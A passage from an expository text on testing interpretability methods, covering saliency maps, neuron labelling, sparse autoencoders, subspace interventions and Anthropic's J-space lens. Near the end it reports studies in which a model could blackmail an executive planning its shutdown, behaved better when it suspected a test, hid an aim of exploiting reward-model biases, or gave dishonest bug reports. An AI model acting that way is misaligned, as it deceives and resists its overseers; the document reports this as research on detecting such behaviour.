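In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren, Adriel Saporta and their co-authors tested how well seven heat-map methods located ten common pathologies on chest X-rays, using radiologists' own outlines as the human benchmark. All seven did consistently worse than the radiologists, according to Ridley in *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for pathologies that were small or had complex shapes, and its maps were more accurate when the model was more confident. The team concluded that heat maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

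This conclusion is sound for a physician who wants a heat map to show where the disease is. But the maps may still have been faithful to the model, because an outline shows where a radiologist sees disease, and the model may have used something else. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly against the outline. A method that marked unusual shapes in the lung might score well, even though it revealed nothing about the network. Agreement with an expert's outline therefore measures a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

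Poor agreement has at least three possible causes: the model relies on the wrong part of the image, the method misrepresents the model, or the map is too coarse. Coarseness probably contributed to Grad-CAM's poor results on small pathologies, since it highlights broad regions by design. Researchers can separate the first two causes by altering the X-ray, for instance by covering the tube, and checking whether the prediction changes. Radiologists have the expertise to suggest what to cover and to recognise when the altered image no longer resembles a real patient's X-ray.

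## Tests of what single neurons appear to represent

Radiologists know what an X-ray shows, so they can suggest which part of it to cover. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the inside of a neural network, so researchers who study a neuron usually begin with examples. They search a dataset for the inputs that activate the neuron most, or use an algorithm to generate an image that activates it strongly. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) accept such pictures as a source of hypotheses but warn that they encourage researchers to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the network's task, and that the neuron's behaviour represents the network's.

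A synthetic image can misrepresent a neuron even when the optimisation works perfectly. Leavitt and Morcos retell Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. Suppose the neuron computes how probable an image is as noise, where each of 10,000 pixels varies independently around medium grey with a standard deviation of one unit. The most probable value for every pixel is medium grey, so the image with the highest activation is a plain grey square, and someone who saw only that square would not guess that the neuron responds to static. The distance between an actual noise image and the square, measured as the root of the summed squared deviations, is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units, and for almost every noise image it lies between 98 and 102.

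### The same neuron in four text collections

Examples from a dataset are real inputs, but which examples turn up depends on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much this can matter. They gave BERT, a language model from 2018, 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that the final layer produces at a special marker, which is a common way to summarise a sentence. They treated each number as a neuron and looked up the sentences that activated it most.

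Neuron 221's top sentences followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, and any one of these patterns would have supported a confident label. The sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Those from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In those from the novels, characters took things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

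To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were chosen for strong activations or at random. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, which is a fixed random mixture of all 768 neurons.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
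|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns among the top sentences were real, but they appeared no more often for single neurons than for arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear theme in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the network. The themes also changed with the collection of sentences, and the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

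Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to differences between the collections. A simple linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using the 768 numbers, so each collection occupies its own region of the space of possible sentences. The other main cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. Within a collection, the cluster furthest along a direction supplies most of the top ten, so those sentences resemble one another whether or not the direction is meaningful. They also list annotator error as a third cause. Annotators often disagreed about random sentences, which suggests that one person can easily see a pattern that another does not.

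Some directions do have a wider meaning, but a minority of the meanings carry over from one collection of text to another. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In the novels, 27% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only 6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in both the novels and the question-answering passages, and about 3% would do so if the trends in the two collections were unrelated.

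This result applies less directly to the neurons in most later studies. BERT's 768 numbers are a running sum to which each layer adds, now usually called the residual stream. Little in the arithmetic of this sum makes a single number more meaningful than a mixture. Later studies mostly examine hidden units inside the blocks whose outputs are added to the sum. The network applies a non-linear function to each of these units separately, which gives a single unit a role that a random mixture of units lacks. The recommendation to test every label on several collections applies to both kinds of neuron.

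### Superposition

A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis mentioned earlier that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several. Two neurons can hold three concepts if each concept has its own pattern of activations:

$$c_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad c_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad c_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

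When only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can measure each concept by multiplying the activations by that concept's pattern and adding the results, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three concepts. Setting negative numbers to zero then leaves only the first concept. If two concepts occur together, each is measured at half strength, and if all three occur, the activations cancel to zero. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

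Each neuron in this example helps represent more than one concept, and those concepts may be unrelated. If large networks work like this, labeling a single neuron explains little, and researchers have to separate the concepts first, for instance with a sparse autoencoder.

### The argument that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence. He went back to the networks, examined neurons together with their incoming and outgoing connections, and retrained older networks to watch their neurons develop.

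The best-known polysemantic neuron belonged to InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review article. In another famous example, the network seemed to store a car detector among unrelated dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example that fits this pattern.

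His retraining experiments are stronger evidence, because they change one thing at a time. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When he added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model size and training data the same, 99% to 100% were. A shortage of neurons therefore cannot be why the original ones were hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, he found neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, rather than the increase in unrelated mixtures expected from superposition.

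For language models, the essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output, called poles, separately because the two sides can do different things. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

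The percentages depend on the threshold between strong and weak activations. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations adds related topics to its list. The audit tool also made mistakes. It recorded unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, although the neuron was often signalling that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata also says that the count changes with depth in the network and with what counts as a single thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are counted once or twice. He offers 90% as a rough guide and warns against treating it as precise.

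Much depends on what counts as related. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which, during training, a neuron comes to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history is credible because the neuron was tracked during training. Without such a record, an ingenious reader can connect almost any two topics, so a claim that they are related is hard to refute. The judgement also depends on what the reader knows. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that contributes the word "John" in prompts about a password cracker and about the author of a Gospel. A reader who does not know that the password cracker is a program named John the Ripper would see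 the two uses as unrelated.

A control can test whether the people or programs labelling neurons see functions where there are none. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built for Tamil, used AI agents to label 120 active neurons from each of several models. For each neuron, the agents saw the 12 contexts with the strongest activations and the six with the most negative ones. The researchers secretly mixed in 96 fake neurons, each assembled from the contexts of different real ones, and the agents found a function in none of them. In the BERT study, by comparison, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of random sets. The control does not address the BERT study's main finding, that a real neuron can have a clear theme in one collection of texts and a different one in another.

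### Objections and a test by prediction

Soon after the essay appeared, MIT Technology Review collected several objections, which *Media Monitor* summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings, and objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thought Cammarata's claim stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open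 question.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Hilton's figure refers to how much of a model's workings researchers can explain, and Cammarata's to how many neurons have a recognisable function. Potts's objection was harder to answer in October, when only a preliminary audit supported the claim about language models. In November, Cammarata and four colleagues published measurements in a companion paper. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

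They first tested whether weak activations matter. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its rare strong activations, which supports Cammarata's decision to judge neurons mainly by their strong activations. They then traced which other neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by the function they perform. Most neurons had only one such group or one that was far more important than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

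The most informative tests start from a written description, because a wrong description leads to wrong predictions. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and a second model used only that description.

- It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to a random text, with 95% accuracy.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues switched the real neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo.
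- It wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

These tests answer the complaint that a reader can justify any label afterwards. For neurons that rarely fire, however, a description that is right 95% of the time can still flag mostly the wrong passages. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and its description is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires strongly. The description will wrongly flag about 50 passages, so only about 2% of the passages it flags will contain a strong activation. The simulation is a harder test, in which the descriptions missed about a quarter of what the neurons contribute.

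Other recent work is consistent with this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The evidence against superposition among neurons does not rule it out elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary. She doubts that it also occurs in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues does not conflict with Goodfire's results, because it looked at numbers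 in the residual stream.

### How many neurons each prediction needs

The 2.9% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group using the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026), reports a comparable measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many of the most strongly activated neurons a model must keep for each token to stay within that limit.

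| Family of models | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold across that family, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. In the largest Gemma 3 model, reading the labels of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take 79 hours at one label per second. The true minimum may be lower, since the strongest neurons are not necessarily the most useful, and many of the 286,000 probably contribute little to the next word. Even so, a network whose neurons are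 all clearly labelled can still be far too large for anyone to follow.

inneratom-ai also qualify the result for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues removed activations only in the experts that the router selects, and left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, 12% are enough to stay within the permitted loss.

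The router may make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert that receives only certain tokens has little chance to respond to others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity, without using the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. They had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. They also had not tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which requires labelling neurons rather than counting them.

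### What a label for every neuron would leave unknown

Even if every neuron had a correct label, the labels would not show how the network combines the neurons. In the two-feature model of drug response, suppose one neuron, $x_1$, outputs +1 for patients who take the drug and −1 for the others, and a second, $x_2$, does the same for carriers of the gene variant. Both neurons can be labelled exactly right whether the network's output is $0.5 + 0.3\,x_1x_2$, in which case the drug harms patients without the variant, or $0.5 + 0.15\,x_1 + 0.15\,x_2$, in which case it helps everyone.

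A label based on what activates a neuron can also omit what the neuron does. The "John" neuron adds the word "John" to the output, but an automated description of when it activates did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so their labels are helpful, but no single label contains the fact.

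Researchers can also study combinations of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B, based on ten million prompts. One group of six neurons governs the use of the article "an". The researchers measured its effect by the divergence between the model's predictions before and after an intervention, which is zero if the predictions are identical. Removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all the other neurons in the same six layers, except four that are always active, produced only 0.053. On the usual definition of divergence, if the model had been certain of the next word, the first figure would mean that the word's probability fell below 1%, and the second that it stayed at about 95%. The six neurons are thus necessary for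 this behaviour and nearly sufficient within those layers, but the rest of the network was still running. Choosing between "a" and "an" is also much simpler than most of the tasks people want explained.

Labels and groups found on ordinary text may also fail on unusual text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong, points out that people study a model's internals largely to anticipate its behaviour in new situations. The author would like to see the same tests on gibberish, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Average loss is a poor guide to such cases. If removing weak activations doubled the loss on 2.9% of tokens and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by about 2.9%, the same as if the damage were spread evenly. A hidden behaviour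 that appears in one text in a million would not noticeably affect the average.

A correct label also does not show whether the model uses the concept sensibly. If a medical model has a neuron for low potassium, a physician still needs to know whether its activation raises or lowers the predicted risk, in which patients, and whether that agrees with medical knowledge. Labels can make these questions easier to ask by giving parts of the model familiar names, but answering them requires experiments on the model and an understanding of the disease.

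Neurons can be useful without a full account of the network. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. In that task, the auditor could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, a considerable advantage over interpreting a single network from scratch.

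## Tests of learned features and simplified versions of a model

The recent argument that people can read neurons directly weakens the original reason for using sparse autoencoders, but it does not show whether the features these autoencoders learn correspond to anything the model uses. A sparse autoencoder is also a simplified version of one part of a model, so it can leave out something that matters.

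### Training and labelling a sparse autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders using a typical procedure. They ran Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, on 500 million tokens of web text and recorded the activations at layer 12, a list of 2,304 numbers for each token. The first half of a sparse autoencoder, the encoder, turns this list into one coefficient for each of 73,728 learned features and sets all but a small number of coefficients, such as 160, to zero. The second half, the decoder, stores a direction for each feature, which is another list of 2,304 numbers. It multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds the results to rebuild the original list. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the difference between the rebuilt list and the original.

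To label a learned feature, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 passages that strongly activated the feature and asked for a short description. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions. Half of the passages activated the feature and the other half were random, so guessing gives 0.5. Using random passages makes the test fairly easy. For example, the label "medical terms" could score well for a feature that responds only to drug doses, because few random passages are about medicine.

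Researchers usually judge the rebuilt activations by the share of the original variance they reproduce. This measure treats errors of equal size as equally important. Suppose the activations are (3, 0.5) and the sparse autoencoder rebuilds them as (3, 0). The rebuilt list keeps 97% of the original's squared length, but if the next layer adds the first number to ten times the second, its result falls from 8 to 3. One of the better sparse autoencoders in the study reproduced 85% of the variance. Its learned features don't describe the other 15%, which may or may not affect the model's behaviour.

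### Comparison with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues first used artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation list by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder with the correct number of learned features and the correct sparsity.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of learned features for every list, recovered 99.9% of the directions. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance. However, the best recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of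 them among the most common. On this evidence, an auditor looking for a rare behaviour has little reason to expect a learned feature for it.

Nobody knows the right answer for a real language model, so the researchers used a control similar to the randomised networks in tests of heat maps. In some versions, the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values throughout training. In a looser version, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

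| Test | Fully trained | Constrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one learned feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches came from the looser version, which could still learn a good deal. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a perpendicular direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly random versions did worse on several tests. They reproduced about 60% of the variance, and the one with a random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 at changing facts.

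In one setting, however, the version with a random decoder and the fully trained one detected concepts with the same accuracy, 0.70. Among tens of thousands of learned features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders, which seems right.

### Unreliable benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same sparse autoencoder with different random seeds, so any variation in the scores was noise. He used this variation to calculate how far apart the scores of two single runs must be to show a real difference.

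| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from one learned feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Detecting a concept from one learned feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a misleading cue (10 learned features) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one classifier but not others (50 learned features) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

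Korznikov and colleagues used the version with five datasets. Their gap of 0.03 between the trained and constrained versions would be too small to be meaningful if it came from single runs, but averaging several runs makes smaller gaps meaningful.

The last two tests measure how removing learned features affects classifiers. In the first, the researcher trains a classifier on biased data in which, for example, all doctors are men, so gender is a misleading cue for profession. The researcher then removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In the second, the researcher removes the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks whether the classifiers for other professions still work.

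Scores on a good test should rise as a sparse autoencoder trains. When Chanin removed 500 learned features, the scores on both of these tests fell during training. On artificial data with 16,384 known directions, the cue test also gave higher scores to worse sparse autoencoders when it removed many learned features.

Developers usually compare similar designs, which is harder. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would produce, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best for each of the three starts. A developer who trains every variant once and keeps the best may therefore be choosing one that scored well because of its random start. The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable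 test, but it also separated similar designs poorly.

### Simplified models on new data

Even a precise score applies only to the kind of data it was measured on. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what happens on other data. They trained small two-layer language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". The models' second layer found the opening bracket that needed closing.

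Friedman and colleagues simplified this second layer by recording the vectors that control its attention on 1,000 training strings and keeping only the few directions in which those vectors varied most. Researchers often do this to plot a model's activations in two or three dimensions. With four directions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions often differed, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have expected the original to make errors that it did not make.

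Another simplification made the second layer attend to a single earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention over several. It matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than the training data, where it erred in the opposite direction, doing slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%. Larger models trained on Java code also differed more from their simplified versions on other programming languages than on Java.

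These simplified models passed a test on thousands of familiar strings, which shows much more of a model's behaviour than one heat map does, but the view was still too narrow. The method keeps the directions that vary most in familiar data. It discards a direction that hardly varies there, even if that direction separates cases that arise only later, and testing on more data of the same kind will not reveal the loss. Experts can help by identifying the new situations that matter. A physician could name the diseases and age groups that are rare in a hospital's records, and the developers could compare the simplified and original models on those patients.

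### Changing activations along a chosen direction

Researchers can also intervene in the model by running it on two inputs, copying part of the activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, they may conclude that this part normally carries the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong.

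One example is a network with one input $x$ and three internal units, whose activations are $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so the network outputs $x$ through the third unit alone.

We run the network with an input of 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and copy in information from a run with an input of 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). We copy only along the direction that raises the first two units equally. Their sum has to change from 1 to 5, so each rises by 2 and the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The first unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the second, which is normally inactive, passed it on to the output.

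Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives milk to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". The researchers searched the units of one layer for a direction that would push the model towards "John" when they copied activations along it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. The best direction reduced the log-odds of the right name by 46.7%, which for a typical sentence lowers the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. But when they copied the activations of the entire layer, the odds of the right name rose slightly. The layer therefore does not seem to carry this information in normal use.

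In a further check, removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output shrank the reduction from 46.7% to 13.5%. The same search succeeded in the residual stream, where it found a direction that changed the predicted name in 74.8% of cases, and still did so in 63.1% after the corresponding part was removed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the search method, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the further check to the small network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. After they removed the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, copying from the run with input 5 gave an output of only 1.8, so the check would reject the genuine direction too.

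This result depends on the length of the remaining part of the direction. Wu and colleagues left it shorter than one unit, although copying along a direction normally requires a length of one. The table shows the output for both choices of length and both directions.

| Direction | Whole direction | Remaining part, original length | Remaining part, length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit (normally used) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
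| First and second units (not normally used) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither choice separates the two directions correctly, so the check is a poor guide in this example.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2's layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model share this task, so one part can matter without changing the prediction by itself. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" because the direction can influence the output. That influence is enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but the experiment with the entire layer shows more about how the model normally works, because it inserts only activations that the layer itself produced.

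### Learned features in practical tasks

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by testing whether learned features are useful. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. A linear classifier trained on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Classifiers that used a few learned features did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

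In December 2025 the team announced a broader change of strategy. It would work on problems that matter for AI safety and judge methods by measurable progress on them, instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Under this approach, a sparse autoencoder has to outperform simpler methods on a given task, whether or not its learned features are the true ones.

Researchers also use learned features to change a model's behaviour, and their conclusions can depend on how they set the strength of the change. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 12 learned features in a Llama model to shift its preference between "is" and "are". They compared the usual feature coefficients with alternative ones that rebuilt the activations at least as accurately. The usual coefficients reversed the preference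 in 175 of 304 cases. When the researchers made both changes the same overall size, the alternative coefficients failed to reverse 11 of these cases and reversed one other. When they matched the changes by their effect on the model's next-word probabilities, the two sets of coefficients agreed in every case.

A change can also have side effects, and the fact-changing test in the first table of this section measures some of them. After a successful edit, the model might answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In Chanin's runs, the score was 0.706 and the first rate was 0.676, so the second must have been about 0.736, meaning that roughly a quarter of the facts that should have stayed the same changed.

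The variation between runs also shows a trade-off. Over the five runs, the first rate had a standard deviation of 0.019, but the average of the two rates had one of only 0.001. So when the edits changed the intended fact more often, they must have preserved the other facts less often, by almost the same amount. The test checks only a chosen list of facts, so it would miss damage to the model's other abilities.

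Other researchers still find sparse autoencoders worthwhile. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a new version. A month later, the company published some of the year's strongest results on reading a model's activations, but it used a different method.

### Anthropic's J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that affect what a model might say, rather than directions that rebuild its activations. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at one token would alter the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

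$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers can then use these directions to list the tokens that the current activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say. They call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the set of activations that combine only a few of its directions, typically up to 25, the J-space. The direction for "spider" is the one that tends to make the model say "spider", so the researchers don't have to guess each direction's label from examples.

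Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

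These exchanges alone do not rule out the objection of Makelov and colleagues that the intervention may have created a path the model does not normally use. Two further experiments partly answer it. In one, the researchers built a representation of the unspoken word without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that hint at the word in different ways. They then split this representation into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part contained only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Exchanging the rest did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their normal values.

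In the other experiment, they removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token over a range of layers. With the widest range, the model could answer almost no multi-step questions, but it did about as well as before at classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. The model therefore seems to need these directions for some tasks in normal use. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, so a sparse autoencoder that reproduces 85% of the variance could in principle miss the J-space entirely.

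The lens can list a concept that the model is not using for its task. Given a Spanish passage, the lens listed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it or continue the text. When the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens can also omit information the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens listed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked how long the line was or asked a question that depended on its length.

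Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for hidden problems in models. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 trials, and the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of trials, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. A developer who saw only the original trials would have judged the model too favourably.

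In another test, a model had learned to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers during training, and to hide this aim. The lens listed "reward" or "bias" even on unrelated questions such as 17 × 23. It never listed either word for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

The J-space can also show what further training has changed. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask. They tested it, without interruptions, on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score was 0.25 before the training and 0.07 after. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the model before this training.

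These results come from one company's own models, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, announces public code and a demonstration on open models. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it does not show how those concepts relate. The researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists. Gurnee and colleagues do not think the lens is enough to monitor a model's safety, partly because a harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as the continuation of the Spanish text did.

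Interpreting the lists can also require expertise. When Sonnet 4.5 read the raw sequence of a protein, the lens listed the protein's biological function. A biologist could check that the function was correct, but would still need an experiment on the model to learn whether it affected the model's answer.

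## Experiments with people who use explanations

The tests so far mostly compared explanations with the models they describe. Users care more about whether an explanation helps them decide well, and even a faithful explanation won't help if they misread or ignore it. Experiments on this question usually give all participants the same predictions, show explanations to only some of them, and compare the groups' decisions. A good explanation should lead people to accept correct predictions more often and wrong ones less often. When people accept a wrong prediction they could have rejected, researchers call it over-reliance.

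### A visible formula for apartment prices

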